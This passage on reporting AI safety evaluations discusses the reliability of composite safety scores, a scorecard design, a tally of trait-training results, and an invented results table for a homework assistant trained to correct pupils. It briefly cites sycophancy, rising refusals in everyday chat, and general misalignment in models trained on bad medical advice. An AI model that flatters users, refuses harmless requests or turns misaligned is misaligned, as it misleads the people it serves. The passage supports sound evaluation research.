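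In the first version of the study, from February 2026, Gringras put $G$ at 0.000, with a 95% interval up to 0.752, and called composite safety indices "statistically incoherent". He later excluded faulty records, including 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model. The revised estimate, from October, is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58. Gringras now makes the weaker claim that the data don't justify using one composite number to decide on a release, and he concedes that they don't prove its reliability is zero.

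The revised conclusion is sound, but the interval is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models and four benchmarks, and it would be equally wide even if composites were fairly reliable. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise $G$ to about 0.51, consistent with the general rule that more tests make a better average. The opposite movements of Opus and Llama are a stronger argument for separate reporting, because they would matter even if the composite were perfectly reliable.

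He proposes a scorecard with no overall score. Its main part is a grid with a row for each safety property and a column for each way of deploying the model. Each score is listed with the average number of cases it takes to produce one more unsafe answer than direct use would. The final part records whether the researchers registered the study, blinded the scoring and checked it with a second scorer.

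OpenAI's 53 evaluations and Gringras's four should be summarized differently. A count or mean over dozens of tests can reasonably show whether an intervention helps broadly, if the full list of results appears beside it. A developer deciding on release needs to see each result, especially the bad ones. A fair headline for the trait training would be that it significantly improved 30 of 53 outside evaluations and worsened three, and that refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

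### A model results table

A results table should have a row for each behaviour and separate the training domain from held-out domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) does this for five qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and conciseness. For each quality, it subtracts the score on held-out data from the score on data like that used in training. The safety score for ORPO, a preference-training method, dropped sharply on held-out data. As with DPO's large drop on news summaries, such a gap is hard to interpret without a baseline, so every row needs one.

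Researchers should note any change of baseline in the affected row of the results table. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice to see whether earlier trait training would protect them. On a general misalignment test, the score fell by 0.08 for the trait-trained model and by 0.36 for the comparison model. In this comparison, though, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some or all of the same protection.

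The table below reports results for the homework company's two versions under its registered plan. All figures are invented. Changes are in percentage points with 95% intervals. For simplicity, the intervals ignore differences between the three trained copies.

| Measure | Required | Baseline | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary: corrects mistakes in held-out subjects** | | | | |
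| Medicine | above +10 | 40% | 0 (−7 to +7) | +30 (+23 to +37) |
| History | above +10 | 42% | +1 (−6 to +8) | +29 (+22 to +36) |
| Grammar | above +10 | 38% | +1 (−6 to +8) | +30 (+23 to +37) |
| **Primary: side effects** | | | | |
| Agrees with pupils who are right | above −5 | 95% | 0 (−2 to +2) | −30 (−34 to −26) |
| Accuracy on general exam questions | above −5 | 80% | 0 (−4 to +4) | 0 (−4 to +4) |
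| Answers harmless requests | above −5 | 98% | 0 (−2 to +2) | −1 (−3 to +1) |
| **Secondary: training domain** | | | | |
| Corrects wrong sums | none | 40% | +30 (+23 to +37) | +30 (+23 to +37) |
| **Verdict** | all six conditions | | Fails on all three subjects | Fails on agreement |

Any exploratory findings would follow in a separate block. The summary at the top of the report then needs one sentence for each version.

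For version A, whose effect did not carry over:

> The training raised the assistant's rate of correcting wrong sums by 30 points, but had no meaningful effect on how often it corrects mistakes in medicine, history or grammar (changes of 0 to 1 point, with all three 95% intervals below the required 10 points).

For version B, whose gain came with an offsetting harm:

The training made the assistant correct mistakes 29 to 30 points more often in subjects it had not trained on, but it also made the assistant agree 30 points less often with pupils who were right. The training failed because the limit for that drop was 5 points.
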